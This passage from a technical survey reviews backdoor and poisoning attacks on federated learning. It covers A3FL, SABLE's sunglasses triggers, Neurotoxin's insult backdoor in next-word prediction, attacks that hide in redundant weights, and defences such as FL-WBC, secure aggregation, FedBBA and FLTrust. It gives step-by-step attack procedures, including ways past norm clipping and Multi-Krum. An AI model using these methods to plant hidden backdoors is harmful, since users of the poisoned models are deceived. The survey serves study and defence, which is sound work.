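Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A3FL*, found that triggers from earlier optimisation attacks worked well on the attacker's model but much less well on the global one. One such attack, F3BA, immediately reached 100% success on the malicious clients' models but stayed below 20% on the global model for the first few rounds.

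The attacker cannot calculate how the global model will change, because it sees neither the honest clients' data nor the server's rule. A3FL therefore prepares for an especially hostile case, in which the server knows the trigger and trains the model to ignore it. The attacker looks for the δ that minimises

E[L(x ⊕ δ, t; θ) + λ · L(x ⊕ δ, t; θ′)],

where θ′ is a copy of the global model trained to minimise E[L(x ⊕ δ, y; θ′)], and y is the image's correct label. The trigger has to fool both the current model and the copy that has tried to unlearn it.

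1. The malicious client copies the global model it has received.
2. It adjusts the trigger's pixels so that both the global model and the copy favour the target class.
3. It trains the copy for one step on images with the trigger and their correct labels.
4. It repeats the last two steps many times, alternating between improving the trigger and unlearning it.
5. It adds the finished trigger to a quarter of its data, trains on the mixture and submits the update.

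Suppose the current model gives the target class a probability of 0.99 when an image carries trigger P and 0.95 when it carries trigger Q. After unlearning, the probabilities are 0.05 for P and 0.60 for Q. An attacker using the simple objective would choose P. With λ = 1, the A3FL objective is 3.01 for P and 0.56 for Q, so an attacker minimising it chooses Q.

λ is a constant λ₀ multiplied by the cosine similarity between the copy and the global model, so the copy counts for less as the two diverge. Without this adjustment, aggressive unlearning could make it hard to find a trigger that fools even the current global model.

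Zhang and colleagues tested A3FL on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients, of which the server drew ten per round. The attackers were active only in the last 100 of 2,000 rounds and used a 5-by-5-pixel trigger. With one malicious client, which the server would draw about ten times in that period, A3FL had a 99.75% success rate under norm clipping. None of the four attacks they compared it with, including DBA, exceeded 13.9%.

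The A3FL paper measured persistence by using five malicious clients and continuing training for 1,000 rounds after the attack. A3FL's success rate was still above 80% at the end, while the other attacks' rates soon fell below 50%. All the attacks started late in training, when backdoors generally last longer.

A3FL lowered ordinary accuracy by at most 0.28 percentage points under plain averaging and eleven defences. Some of the defences lowered it much more. Without an attacker, accuracy was 92% with plain averaging, 66% with the median and 40% with Bulyan.

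It is less clear how much the simulated unlearning contributes. Zhang and colleagues tried several values of λ₀, including 0, which removes the unlearning term from the objective. Under norm clipping, success rates differed by only 0.5 points across these values. They conclude that the attack does not depend on careful tuning, but the result also means that optimising the trigger against the current global model alone was almost as effective in this test. The earlier attacks had kept the malicious model close to the global one, and dropping that restriction may explain much of A3FL's lead. The test measured success during the attack, so the unlearning term may still help the backdoor persist afterwards.

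Optimised triggers also make success rates harder to interpret, because a pattern computed to push the global model toward the target class could cause some images to be misclassified even without a backdoor. Testing the same pattern on a model trained without the attacker would show how much the poisoning adds to the success rate.

### Sunglasses and a blue cap

*Beyond Corner Patches* (Herath, Zhao and Bagchi, 2026) uses everyday objects as triggers instead of pixel patterns, which look out of place in a photograph. The work on model replacement had already used natural features as triggers, but the attacker had to find suitable photographs. In *Beyond Corner Patches*, the attacker makes them with MGIE, an AI image editor that follows written instructions.

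In one test, the global model classifies people's hair colour. The attacker gives MGIE a photograph of a face with the instruction "add black sunglasses to this person". The editor changes only the area around the eyes. The attacker discards pictures with obvious flaws and labels the others "black hair". In a second test, the editor places a small blue cap above a stop sign, and the attacker labels the picture as another kind of sign.

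In principle, someone could set off these backdoors by wearing sunglasses in front of a camera or attaching a cap to a real sign. The experiments used edited pictures, and Herath and colleagues leave fully physical tests to future work.

Their attack, SABLE, also changes how the malicious clients train. It minimises

L_class + λ_sep · max(0, m − ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖²) + λ_reg · D.

L_class is the classification loss on original pictures with their correct labels and edited ones with the target label. φ(x) and φ(x′) are the features the network extracts just before its last layer from an original picture and its edited version. The middle term pushes these features apart until their squared distance reaches the margin m. Both pictures show the same person against the same background, so the network learns to react to the sunglasses and not to the face. D is the average squared difference between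 the malicious client's weights and the global ones. Penalising D makes the update stand out less, as in constrain-and-scale.

Herath and colleagues compared SABLE with plain training on original and edited pictures, which uses neither the two extra terms nor any scaling. Two of eight clients were malicious, and all eight took part in every round. FilterFL is a defence that extracts what the updates have added to the model and tries to exclude backdoor components. The table shows attack success rates in percent, for ResNet-18 on faces and VGG-16 on road signs.

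| Server's rule | Faces, plain training | Faces, SABLE | Signs, plain training | Signs, SABLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 77.2 | 81.3 | 96.6 | 100 |
| Trimmed mean | 80.0 | 86.5 | 97.8 | 99.4 |
| Multi-Krum | 52.1 | 84.5 | 63.4 | 98.4 |
| FLAME | 59.3 | 59.8 | 98.8 | 99.4 |
| FilterFL | 62.1 | 87.8 | 89.8 | 90.0 |

SABLE made the largest difference under Multi-Krum, which is consistent with SABLE's penalty on distance from the global model. But accuracy on ordinary faces was then 79.5%, compared with 87.5% when only the six honest clients trained. FLAME limited both attacks to about 60% success on faces but hardly affected them on road signs.

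Herath and colleagues' tables support the conclusion that several defences fail against natural-looking triggers when a quarter of the clients are malicious. They don't support the paper's broader conclusion that tests with corner patches can substantially underestimate the threat, because neither the plain attack nor SABLE uses a corner patch. Both attacks appear to use the same sunglasses and caps, so the tables compare two ways of training rather than two kinds of trigger. The paper also states that natural triggers alone do not reliably get past the defences.

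Under Multi-Krum, plain training with sunglasses succeeded 52.1% of the time, while Lian and colleagues' full pixel trigger reached only 9.4% on CIFAR-10. This comparison doesn't show that the trigger made the difference, because Lian and colleagues had four malicious clients among 100, which could explain it by itself. Their corner experiment is better evidence that results for one standard patch do not carry over to others, since just moving the same four bars changed how well a split backdoor survived Neural Cleanse.

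A common object is also a risky trigger for the attacker. Anyone who wears sunglasses may set off the backdoor by accident, and a server that tests the model on photographs of such people would notice the errors. Some honest clients would probably also train on correctly labelled photographs of people in sunglasses, which would weaken the backdoor. The blue cap avoids both problems because hardly any ordinary photograph of a stop sign contains one.

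## Poisoning neurons and rarely changed weights (2021 to 2026)

A backdoor with any kind of trigger tends to fade once the attacker stops submitting updates, because honest training gradually overwrites the weights that hold it. From 2021 onward, several groups tried to prevent this catastrophic forgetting by placing the backdoor in weights that honest training hardly changes.

### Why some weights keep a malicious change

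Suppose honest training has settled a weight at the value that minimises the main-task loss, and an attacker then shifts it by a small amount d. The loss rises by about ½ · h · d², where h is the second derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. A large h means that the loss curves steeply around its lowest point. The gradient after the shift is h · d, so one honest step with learning rate r reduces the shift from d to

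(1 − r · h) · d.

With r = 0.1 and h = 4, each step removes 40% of the shift, and 0.6% remains after ten steps. With h = 0.01, each step removes 0.1%, and 99% remains after ten steps. Weights with a small h are useful to an attacker because changing them barely affects accuracy on the main task, and honest training reverses the change slowly.

This calculation treats each weight separately, although the weights of a real network interact. In 2021, Sun, Li and colleagues, in *FL-WBC*, derived the corresponding estimate for a whole federated model. (They are a different team from the one that tested norm clipping.) Let δ be the list of differences that an attack has made to all the weights. In a round without attackers, each honest client's training step multiplies δ by

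I − r · H,

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a list unchanged, and H is the Hessian, a table of the loss's second derivatives for every pair of weights. The server then averages the results over the clients. If H · δ is zero for every client and every step, the attack's effect stays in the model in full. Mathematicians say that δ then lies in the kernel of H. In tests on Fashion-MNIST, Sun and colleagues found that H · δ was nearly zero whenever an attack was effective.

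### Poisoning neurons in redundant space

Earlier the same year, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2021) had built an attack on this principle in *Deep Model Poisoning Attack on Federated Learning*. They had observed in previous work that training noticeably changes only a small part of a network's neurons, and that most hardly change once the model has converged. They call the neurons that hardly change the network's "redundant space", and the ones that the attacker fills with the backdoor "poisoning neurons". They use the word "neuron" loosely, because their formulas apply to single weights, and a neuron has many.

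The attacker controls one client and has no accomplices. It holds correctly labelled examples as well as poisoned ones that carry the target label, and it trains on the two sets in turn, as in alternating minimisation. For the main task, it minimises

L_M + ρ1 · ‖Δ_m − Δ_ben‖.

L_M is the cross-entropy loss on the correct examples, Δ_m is the change this training makes to the weights, and Δ_ben is the average honest update. The second term is the distance penalty that Bhagoji and colleagues used, weighted by ρ1 (rho). The attacker again estimates Δ_ben from the last change in the global model.

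For the adversarial task, the attacker minimises

L_A + ρ2 · Σ h_i · (Δθ_i)², with the sum running over all weights.

L_A is the loss on the poisoned examples, Δθ_i is the change to weight i, and h_i is the second derivative of the main-task loss for that weight, which the attacker calculates on its own correct examples. The penalty steers the backdoor away from weights that matter to the main task. A weight with h = 0.01 can move 20 times as far as one with h = 4 before it adds the same penalty. Researchers in continual learning, where one network learns several tasks one after another, had studied how to use such unimportant weights to keep a new task from erasing an old one. Zhou and colleagues also use the idea to protect the new task, which here is the backdoor.

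An attack then runs as follows.

1. The malicious client downloads the global model and calculates the second derivatives.
2. It trains on a small batch of correct examples with the first objective.
3. It trains on a small batch of poisoned examples with the second objective.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the model converges, keeping the changes from the two kinds of training apart.
5. It submits η1 · Δ_m + (n/η) · Δ_p, where Δ_p is the change from the poisoned examples.

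In this formula, η1 is a small factor for the honest part, η is the server's learning rate, and n is the number of clients selected for the round. The poisoned part is therefore still scaled up to offset the averaging, as in model replacement. With the settings Zhou and colleagues list, n/η is 250 on MNIST and 20 on CIFAR-10.

The scaling undermines Zhou and colleagues' claim that the update looks normal. The ρ1 penalty limits Δ_m but not Δ_p, the part the attacker multiplies. When they compared malicious and honest updates across the first four layers, three differed. The total looked similar only because the remaining layer has the most weights, so a server that compared updates layer by layer might have noticed the attack.

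### What the experiments measured

Zhou and colleagues tested their method on MNIST with 20 clients and CIFAR-10 with 50, both with non-IID data. Ten clients took part in each round, and the attacker had 100 poisoned examples. They compared the method with model replacement that used a pixel pattern. The malicious client either behaved honestly at first and then attacked in every round, or attacked once.

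When the attack continued, its success rate on CIFAR-10 exceeded 90%, higher than model replacement's. After a single attack, its success rate fell slowly, while model replacement's dropped sharply. Zhou and colleagues show the persistence results only as curves and don't state how many rounds the backdoor survived.

Setting ρ2 to zero raised main-task accuracy, which fits poorly with the theory because it removes the penalty that is supposed to keep the backdoor away from important weights. The paper attributes the result to the penalty pushing training toward weights that are unimportant to the main task, but changes to such weights should be harmless. The paper discusses this variant only for the continuing attack, so it remains unclear how much the penalty helps the backdoor persist after a single attack.

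They also tested two defences, again with an attack in every round. Under norm clipping, the success rate on MNIST was still above 90%. Krum rejected the malicious update in some rounds, but the backdoor persisted through those rounds until Krum accepted another malicious update. Neither test shows that a single update would get past these defences, and clipping would remove most of the scaling that a single-update attack depends on.

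Zhou and colleagues say that model replacement is ineffective as a single-shot attack because later training makes the model forget the backdoor. Bagdasaryan and colleagues had reported about 100% success, but they measured it right after the scaled update, whereas Zhou and colleagues followed the backdoor through later rounds. The sharp drop they describe implies that model replacement worked at first.

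The triggers also differed. Bagdasaryan and colleagues got their most durable backdoors from rare sentences, inserted late in training, while Zhou and colleagues used a pixel pattern on small images. In single-round tests, also with pixel patterns, Nguyen and colleagues likewise found near-total success followed by a decline. It would therefore be more accurate to call the attack short-lived under these conditions than ineffective.

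The attack is also slow to prepare. A full Hessian for a network with a million weights would have a trillion entries. The penalty uses only one entry per weight, but Zhou and colleagues still call the calculation time-consuming. They suggest that a server could defend itself by dropping clients that reply late.

### Neurotoxin: avoiding the weights that honest clients change most

*Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) chooses the weights with much less computation. It relies on the observation that a few weights account for most of the length of an average honest update, so an attacker only has to keep the backdoor out of those few.

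1. The malicious client takes the last change in the global model as a forecast of what honest clients will change next.
2. It lists the k percent of weights that changed most.
3. It trains on poisoned examples and, at every step, sets the gradient to zero for the weights on the list.
4. It submits the result, using any other technique it likes, such as scaling or a limit on distance.

Step 3 is the only addition to an ordinary backdoor attack, and it takes one line of code. The following example has five weights and k = 40, so the attacker avoids two of them.

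| Weight | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last honest change | −0.90 | −0.02 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| Malicious change, ordinary attack | 0.50 | 0.30 | −0.20 | −0.10 | 0.40 |
| Malicious change, Neurotoxin | 0 | 0.30 | −0.20 | 0 | 0.40 |

Weights 1 and 4 account for 99.9% of the squared length of the honest change. If the next honest round resembles the last, it more than cancels the ordinary attack's changes to both. It moves weight 2 by only −0.02, which leaves 0.28 of the malicious 0.30. Because the attacker applies the restriction during training, training can encode the backdoor in the other three weights alone. In a real network the attacker avoids a much smaller share of the weights, and Zhang and colleagues found that the method improves durability only when k is small.

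The Neurotoxin paper compares its attack with edge-case attacks, which use inputs that are rare in the honest clients' data. Neurotoxin instead uses weights that the honest clients' updates rarely change. An attacker can do both at once, and four of the ten tasks in the paper's experiments combined them.

The tasks were next-word prediction, sentiment analysis and image classification. Each had 1,000 to 8,000 clients, ten of which took part in each round. The attacker controlled one client in each round it attacked. It attacked in at least 40 rounds, because an ordinary attack needed that many to reach 100% success on all the triggers. The server clipped every update to the tightest limit that did not disturb training.

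Zhang and colleagues define a backdoor's lifespan as the number of rounds after the last attack until its success rate drops below a threshold, normally 50%. In tests on Reddit posts, a typical backdoor made the model complete "People in Athens are" with an insult. The ordinary attack's success rate fell below 50% after 11 rounds and reached zero after 24. With Neurotoxin, it stayed above 50% for 67 rounds and above zero for more than 170. Zhang and colleagues describe this as five times as long, though 67 rounds is about six times 11. In general, they claim only that Neurotoxin can double the durability of the best earlier backdoors.

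Zhang and colleagues also report that Neurotoxin can plant backdoors triggered by a single word. They argue that earlier attacks failed to do this because honest clients nearly always overwrite the weights that represent one word.

Even 170 rounds is short compared with the longest experiment, which lasted 2,200. An attacker would still have to return regularly or attack just before the operator releases the model. The attacker also needs two successive global models to calculate the last change, so a phone that takes part only once can't carry out the attack.

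A weight that has changed little recently does not always have a small second derivative. It may have stopped changing because it has reached the bottom of a steep valley of the loss, in which case honest training will quickly move it back if the attacker moves it. Neurotoxin would treat such a weight as safe to change, but the penalty by Zhou and colleagues would not. However, their second derivatives come from the attacker's own data, which may not resemble other clients' data in a non-IID federation, whereas the change in the global model reflects every client's training.

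### Weights that are idle but not useless

In *Towards Practical Backdoor Attacks on Federated Learning Systems*, Shi, Ji and colleagues (2024), from Zhejiang University and other institutions, point out a further difficulty. Some weights hardly change because they have hardly any effect on the output, so no amount of training will make them carry a backdoor. The researchers therefore give each weight two scores. The attacker looks for weights with low redundancy, which is the largest change in a weight over a number of past rounds, and high sensitivity, which is the average size of its gradient on trigger inputs labelled with the target class, minus the average size on normal inputs.

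A threshold θ sets how many weights the attacker selects. With θ = 30, the attacker selects weights that are among both the 30% most sensitive and the 30% least changed in their layer, which came to about 15% of all weights. The attacker first trains the model normally, then freezes all other weights and trains the selected ones on a mixture of normal and trigger inputs.

Two additions make the backdoor last longer. The first penalises the gradient that random noise images produce at the selected weights. Shi and colleagues reason that if even noise has no effect on these weights, other clients' data probably won't either. The second follows the connections that respond most strongly to the trigger and increases their weights until main-task accuracy starts to fall. When the task was detecting eye disease from retinal images, the first addition raised the backdoor's success rate by 22% and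 the second by 31%, measured 20 rounds after the attack. Both lowered main-task accuracy by less than one percent.

The other main tasks were recognizing faces, predicting loan repayment and detecting malicious comments, with 10 to 100 clients, one of them malicious. With θ = 30, at least 88% of trigger inputs received the attacker's label at the end of training on all four tasks. The main benefit was a smaller loss of ordinary accuracy. In the round of the attack, accuracy on the loan records fell by 4.3%, compared with 21.3% when the attacker used every weight. On faces, where each person's pictures were on a single client, it fell by 21.4% instead of 46.2%, which is still easy to notice.

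To test persistence, Shi and colleagues attacked once, in round 20 of the retina task. A backdoor in redundant weights outlasted one in randomly chosen weights, as the theory predicts. But a backdoor spread over the whole network lasted longest, because it had changed the model so drastically that honest training took longer to undo it. An attacker willing to damage the main task can therefore make a backdoor last longer by spreading it over the whole network than by restricting it to redundant weights.

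The attacker also must watch the global model for some time to tell which weights are redundant. When Shi and colleagues let it observe the model less often, the backdoor became somewhat less persistent. They suggest that a client the server selects only a few times may have to rely on its own clean data instead.

The attack had success rates above 93% on all four open-source federated learning platforms tested, including Google's TensorFlow Federated and WeBank's FATE. It took less than 30 seconds, well within the two minutes that these platforms usually wait for a client. These tests, which used the loan records, show that the platforms' software did not prevent a client from replacing its model, but not that any live federation was vulnerable.

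The coordinate-wise median hindered the attack. Where honest clients barely change a weight, their values lie close together, so the median ignores a malicious value far outside them. An attack repeated over many rounds succeeded only about 34% of the time, but adding a penalty on the size of the attacker's changes raised the rate to 85%. In a test on EMNIST, an attacker with 1% of the clients reached almost 100% success without a defence but needed 10% of the clients under norm clipping. Shi and colleagues conclude that their attack may not work well in federations with millions of clients, and they believe that no existing attack does.

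### Attacking the weights that matter most

A second line of work targets important weights instead. Guo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Poisoning with A Pill* that changes to unimportant weights are wasted and only make an update more conspicuous. Research on network pruning suggests that large weights usually contribute most to a model's performance, so they are the better targets.

The "pill" is a thin strand of the network, with one neuron in each layer except the last two, which have one per class. The attacker starts from a random neuron in the first layer, then in each following layer picks the neuron whose connections to the previous choice have the largest sum of weights. The attacker applies an existing attack, such as one by Fang and colleagues, to the strand alone and inserts the result into an otherwise honest-looking update. The connections between the strand and the rest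 of the network are then reduced toward zero, so that the other neurons interfere less with the poison.

On Fashion-MNIST, with IID data and 10 malicious clients out of 50, the method raised the error rate in 23 of 28 combinations of attack and server rule. When applied to a simple attack that reverses the sign of the client's update, it raised the error under Multi-Krum from 10.8% to 76.4%. But it lowered the error under plain averaging, which filters nothing, from 94.3% to 66.7%, because the attacker changed fewer weights.

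Guo and colleagues also built pills from the smallest weights for comparison. The large-weight version did more damage in 41 of 56 cases, so targeting important weights usually helped.

The two approaches conflict less than they seem to, because they have different goals. Guo and colleagues measure the model's overall error. Their attacker wants to break the main task, so it needs weights that the task depends on. Durability matters less because the attacker can renew the damage as training continues. A backdoor attacker wants the main task to keep working and the hidden behaviour to survive after the attacker leaves.

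They also rank weights by different properties. Guo and colleagues use size, Neurotoxin uses recent change, and Zhou and colleagues use the curvature of the loss. A large weight that has stopped changing could be chosen by both kinds of attack. Shi and colleagues likewise note that some of their redundant weights are large, especially after the attack. Their sensitivity score is also a compromise, since it excludes weights that are merely idle.

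### Removing unused neurons

If a backdoor sits in neurons that the main task does not need, a defender could delete those neurons. Fine-pruning, a defence from centralised training, runs clean inputs through a finished model, records how strongly each neuron responds on average, and removes neurons one at a time, starting with the least active. It then briefly retrains the remaining network.

Shi and colleagues tested this on their retina model. Their attack was more vulnerable to pruning than a backdoor spread over the whole network, and its success rate dropped sharply once the defender removed more than 40% of the neurons. But main-task accuracy also fell noticeably, whereas in centralised training it stayed high even when more than 60% were removed. They attribute this difference to the defender having only one client's examples, on which a neuron can look idle even though other clients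 need it. Retraining on the same limited data greatly reduced accuracy, so they left that step out.

The earlier pruning method by Wu and colleagues avoids part of this problem because it relies on reports from all the clients, but malicious clients can send false reports.

Deleting the smallest weights, as developers do to compress a model, is not a reliable defense because the attacker's weights may not be small. Removing idle neurons is also unlikely to stop an attack like the pill, which selects neurons with large weights.

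### Noise from the honest clients

In Sun and colleagues' formula, whether an attack's effect survives depends on the honest clients' Hessians. Sun and colleagues placed the defence on the clients because the server has no access to these Hessians. Their method, FL-WBC (White Blood Cell for Federated Learning), adds noise only where an attack could persist.

1. After each training step, an honest client compares the change in every weight with the change in the previous step. If the two are nearly equal, the gradient has hardly changed, which indicates a small second derivative.
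2. It draws a random number for each weight.
3. Where the difference from step 1, divided by the learning rate, is smaller than the random number's absolute value, the client adds the number, multiplied by the learning rate, to the weight.

This replaces calculating the Hessian, which would take too long. In the experiments, more than 60% of the Hessian's elements were zero in most training steps, which leaves many places to hide an attack. Adding noise only in those places should harm the main task less than adding it to every weight, as differential privacy does.

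Sun and colleagues tested the defence on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 against a targeted attack like the one Bhagoji and colleagues introduced. In about one round in ten, five of the ten clients were malicious. The team counted the rounds until the model's confidence in the false label for a single picture fell below 50%.

| Defence | IID data | Non-IID data |
|---|---|---|
| FL-WBC, less than 5% accuracy lost | 1 round | Within 5 rounds |
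| Differential privacy, less than 5% accuracy lost | More than 5 rounds | More than 10 rounds |
| Median or trimmed mean | More than 10 rounds | More than 10 rounds |

Faster recovery lowers accuracy more. On non-IID data, removing the attack's effect within two rounds with FL-WBC reduced the model's accuracy by up to 15%. Sun and colleagues explain that a client with only a few classes trains only part of the network, which leaves more weights where an attack can persist. Attacks on ten pictures at once were easier to remove than attacks on one, because they need more of these weights. Adding FL-WBC to the median shortened recovery to one round on IID data and five on non-IID data, while reducing accuracy by less than 7%.

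Sun and colleagues describe the effect of an undefended attack as long-lasting, while Zhang and colleagues say that ordinary backdoors vanish quickly. Their numbers are compatible because they apply these descriptions to similar durations, ten rounds and 11 rounds respectively.

Because FL-WBC runs on the clients, it works under secure aggregation, unlike most of the defences described so far. However, enough honest clients have to run it, and they all lose some accuracy. It also doesn't block malicious updates, so an attack still corrupts the model's predictions in the round when it happens.

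Sun and colleagues argue, without testing it, that attackers cannot adapt to the defence because the noise is random and depends on data they cannot see. But an attacker could, without predicting the noise, choose weights whose second derivatives are just large enough that honest clients add no noise to them, though ordinary training would then weaken the backdoor faster. The experiments did not include the attack by Zhou and colleagues, and Neurotoxin did not yet exist. Sun and colleagues did strengthen their own attack by training it to keep its changes within the kernel of the Hessian.

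## Why averaging hides a poisoned update, and what detectors can see (2017 to 2026)

FL-WBC runs on the clients because the server lacks the data needed to find the vulnerable weights. This lack of information also makes attackers hard to catch. The server has no access to training examples, and secure aggregation hides individual updates from it too. Even when the server can inspect individual updates, malicious ones are hard to identify because honest updates differ widely and many clients take part too rarely for it to build up a record of them.

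### Weights without the data

In centralised training, an engineer who suspects label flipping can open the files and look for airplanes labelled "bird". A federated server receives only a model update from each client, which is a list of perhaps a million numbers. No single number represents a trigger, and many different datasets could have produced nearly the same list.

Testing a submitted model on ordinary images seldom reveals a backdoor. If one image in a million contains the trigger, a random test set of 10,000 images has a 99% chance of not including the trigger.

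*RAB²-DEF* (Rodríguez-Barroso, Luzón and Herrera, 2024) compares the reasons for client models' predictions instead of the models' accuracy. The server estimates how much each part of a test image contributes to each model's prediction, then checks how closely these explanations agree across clients. It gives zero weight to any client whose agreement score falls short of the highest score by more than about three times the average shortfall. If the shortfalls follow an exponential distribution, as the method assumes, this cutoff would also exclude about 5% of honest clients.

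Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues report that the defence works against both backdoors and attacks on general accuracy. It needs a small set of ordinary test images on the server, and it would miss a backdoor that doesn't make the model's explanations for those images look unusual.

### How secure aggregation hides the updates

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) describes a protocol that reveals only the sum of the clients' updates to the server. Each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts from its own. These random numbers cancel when the server adds the updates together.

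Suppose clients A, B and C hold updates of 2, 3 and 25 for one weight. A and B agree on the mask 40, A and C on 75, and B and C on 12. All arithmetic is modulo 100, so the clients add or subtract 100 until each result lies between 0 and 99.

| Client | Update | Masks | Submitted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | +40, +75 | 17 |
| B | 3 | −40, +12 | 75 |
| C | 25 | −75, −12 | 38 |

The submitted numbers add up to 130, which is 30 modulo 100 and equals 2 + 3 + 25. But three clients with updates of 10 each would have submitted the same numbers if their masks had been 40, 67 and 5. Both sets of masks are equally likely because the clients draw them uniformly at random, so the server cannot determine whether one client contributed most of the change or all three contributed equally.

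Phones often lose their connection, and then the masks no longer cancel. If C disappears before submitting, A and B's numbers add up to 92, although their updates add up to 5. The extra 87 is the sum of the masks they shared with C. To prepare for this, every client splits the secrets behind its masks into shares and distributes them among the others. Any group of clients above a set size can recover the secrets, but a smaller group learns nothing from its shares. The server asks the remaining clients for their shares of C's secrets, reconstructs the 87 and subtracts it.

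This creates a new risk if C was only slow. Once the server knows C's masks, it could unmask a late submission of 38 and read the 25. Each client therefore adds a second random mask, known only to itself, and splits that mask into shares too. The server may recover a client's pairwise masks if the client dropped out, or its second mask if it did not. Honest clients never release shares of both for the same client.

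Two clients agree on a short secret and expand it into a list of random-looking numbers, one per weight. For 1,024 clients and about a million weights, the protocol needs 1.73 times as much communication as sending the updates unmasked. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2017) describes the full protocol and proves that it protects privacy even if the server is malicious and any subset of clients drops out.

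Later work has mostly aimed to make these protocols more efficient. *LightSecAgg* (2021) identifies reconstructing dropped clients' masks as a major bottleneck for large federations. *Flamingo* (2023), which keeps the pairwise masks, describes encryption schemes that can add encrypted numbers as too resource-intensive for the long weight lists of federated learning.

The protocol protects honest clients from the server, but Bonawitz and colleagues assume that every client follows it, so it offers no defense against dishonest ones. *SAFELearning* (2021) points out that hiding the local models lets an attacker submit any parameters it likes.

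The limited range of numbers does not stop a malicious client from scaling its update by the number of participants, as model replacement requires. If 1,024 clients each submit values between 0 and 65,535, the arithmetic needs room for sums of up to about 67 million. A malicious client can submit a value anywhere in that larger range, because its masked number looks as random as any other.

The server still has the sum of the updates, and a large attack can change its length. Suppose 99 honest updates have length 1 and lie at right angles to one another, so their sum has length 10. If an attacker adds an update of length 30 at right angles to the rest, the length of the sum grows to about 32. A server set up to expect a length of about 10 could detect this and discard the round, but it could not identify which client to exclude. An attacker could also spread the change over 30 rounds, adding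 an update of length only 1 each time.

### Unusual clients with short histories

Even without secure aggregation, a malicious update can go unnoticed because honest updates vary widely on non-IID data. A server that filters strictly also excludes honest clients with rare data. Wang and colleagues add that inspecting updates to find attackers may violate clients' privacy.

A server could judge clients more fairly by their behaviour over time. FedBBA, a defence by Wehbi and colleagues, does this by combining a check of each round's updates with a reputation score for every client.

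To check for poisoning, the server looks for a direction in which the updates have an unusual distribution. It measures this by kurtosis, which is about 3 for a bell curve, higher when a few values lie far out, and lower when the values form two large groups. In a demonstration with 30 clients, ten of them malicious, the method separated the malicious clients from the honest ones, while principal component analysis did not. If the updates within each group were identical, the kurtosis along the line between the groups would be 1.5. With one attacker among 40 clients, it would be about 38, so the server has to search for both low and high values.

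The reputation score is

R = αH + βG,

where H is the share of a client's past actions that the server judged correct, G measures how much its gradients have varied over recent rounds, and α and β are weights that add up to 1. The server raises the scores of clients that pass the check, lowers those of suspicious clients, and gives clients with higher scores more influence on the average. The formula for G appears to contain a slip. It is a variance, so adding it rewards clients whose updates fluctuate, although the paper says the score should reward consistency.

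In tests with up to 30% malicious clients, FedBBA reduced attack success to between about 1.1% and 11%, compared with 23% to 76% for two other defences. Accuracy on ordinary traffic signs stayed between about 95% and 98%. The server drew 40 of 300 clients per round, so each client took part about 13 times in 100 rounds. Bonawitz and colleagues give 10,000 of ten million phones as an example of a real selection. At that rate, a phone takes part once in 1,000 rounds on average, and most phones would have no useful reputation by the end of training.

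### What the hardness results prove

The difficulties so far come from limits on what the server can observe. Wang and colleagues also proved two results about backdoors that hold even if the server has unlimited time to examine the finished model.

The first concerns adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to make a trained model misclassify them. Suppose that changes of length at most ε are enough to make a network give the attacker's labels to k chosen inputs. Under certain conditions, an attacker can then change the weights of one layer so that the network gives the same labels to the unaltered inputs. The network's answers on a given set of ordinary examples stay exactly the same. The change to the weights has a size of at most

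ε · √k / ρ.

Here ρ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of features that reach the layer for every ordinary and attacked example. It is close to zero when one example's features are nearly a linear combination of the others'.

The proof constructs the new weights directly. Let W be the layer's current weights, a the features of an attacked input and a′ the features of its altered version. The attacker needs new weights W′ that satisfy two conditions:

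- W′a = Wa′ for every attacked input, so the later layers receive the numbers that lead to the attacker's label.
- W′b = Wb for the features b of every ordinary example, so nothing changes for those examples.

These linear equations have a solution if no example's features are a linear combination of the other examples' features. A layer that receives 1,000 features can meet this condition for at most 1,000 examples, but CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. The theorem also assumes a fully connected network, in which every neuron receives input from all neurons in the previous layer, with weight matrices of norm at most 1. The paper's experiments use convolutional image classifiers, which do not have this structure.

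The size of the change matters too. With 100 attacked inputs and ε = 0.5, the bound is 1 if ρ is 5, but 50 if ρ is 0.1. A bound of 1 would fit within the norm limit of 2 from the paper's CIFAR-10 tests, but a bound of 50 doesn't guarantee that a small change exists. A lower bound in the same theorem shows that the construction needs large changes when an attacked input is very close to an ordinary one. Wang and colleagues take this as indirect support for choosing edge cases.

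They conclude that defending against backdoors is at least as hard as defending against adversarial examples, which remains a major open problem. But the theorem shows only that suitable weights exist, not that an attacker can find them without the honest clients' data or get them past the server's aggregation rule. Its guarantee also covers only the listed examples, not new pictures of the same kind.

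In their second result, on detection, Wang and colleagues suppose that the defender has a network f and a function g that gives the correct answer for every input. They show that deciding whether f and g agree on all inputs is NP-hard. A method that always decided this quickly could also be used to quickly solve a large class of difficult problems, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

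The proof starts from one of these problems, 3-SAT. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and the task is to decide whether any choice of true and false values satisfies them all. Wang and colleagues turn any such puzzle into a network whose output is above zero for some input if the puzzle has a solution, and zero everywhere if it has none. Checking whether this network ever differs from one that always returns zero therefore shows whether the puzzle has a solution.

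This result covers only exact detection in the worst case. Its definition of a backdoor includes any disagreement with g, even ordinary mistakes that no attacker planted. The result does not rule out a method that finds most real backdoors, or one that examines the updates instead of the finished model. For example, Neural Cleanse weakened pixel triggers in experiments by Lian and colleagues, though it did not solve the general problem.

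Wang and colleagues also state a proposition that gradient-based searches are unlikely to find backdoors in extremely small regions of the input space, but the printed proof contains an error. They describe the region where the average input value is at least one half as exponentially small, but for uniformly random inputs it is half of the space. Raising the threshold to three quarters would fix the construction. Even then, the result would apply to a search that starts from random inputs, whereas a defender can start from real photographs.

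### FLTrust: a reference update from trusted data

When the server can see individual updates, it can compare them with an update it trusts. Cao and colleagues proposed this in *FLTrust* (2021). In every round, the server produces the trusted update by training the global model on its own small clean dataset, as a client would.

1. It calculates the cosine similarity between each client's update and its own.
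2. It gives zero weight to updates with a negative similarity.
3. It rescales the others to the length of its own update, which cancels any scaling by an attacker.
4. It averages them, using the similarities as weights.

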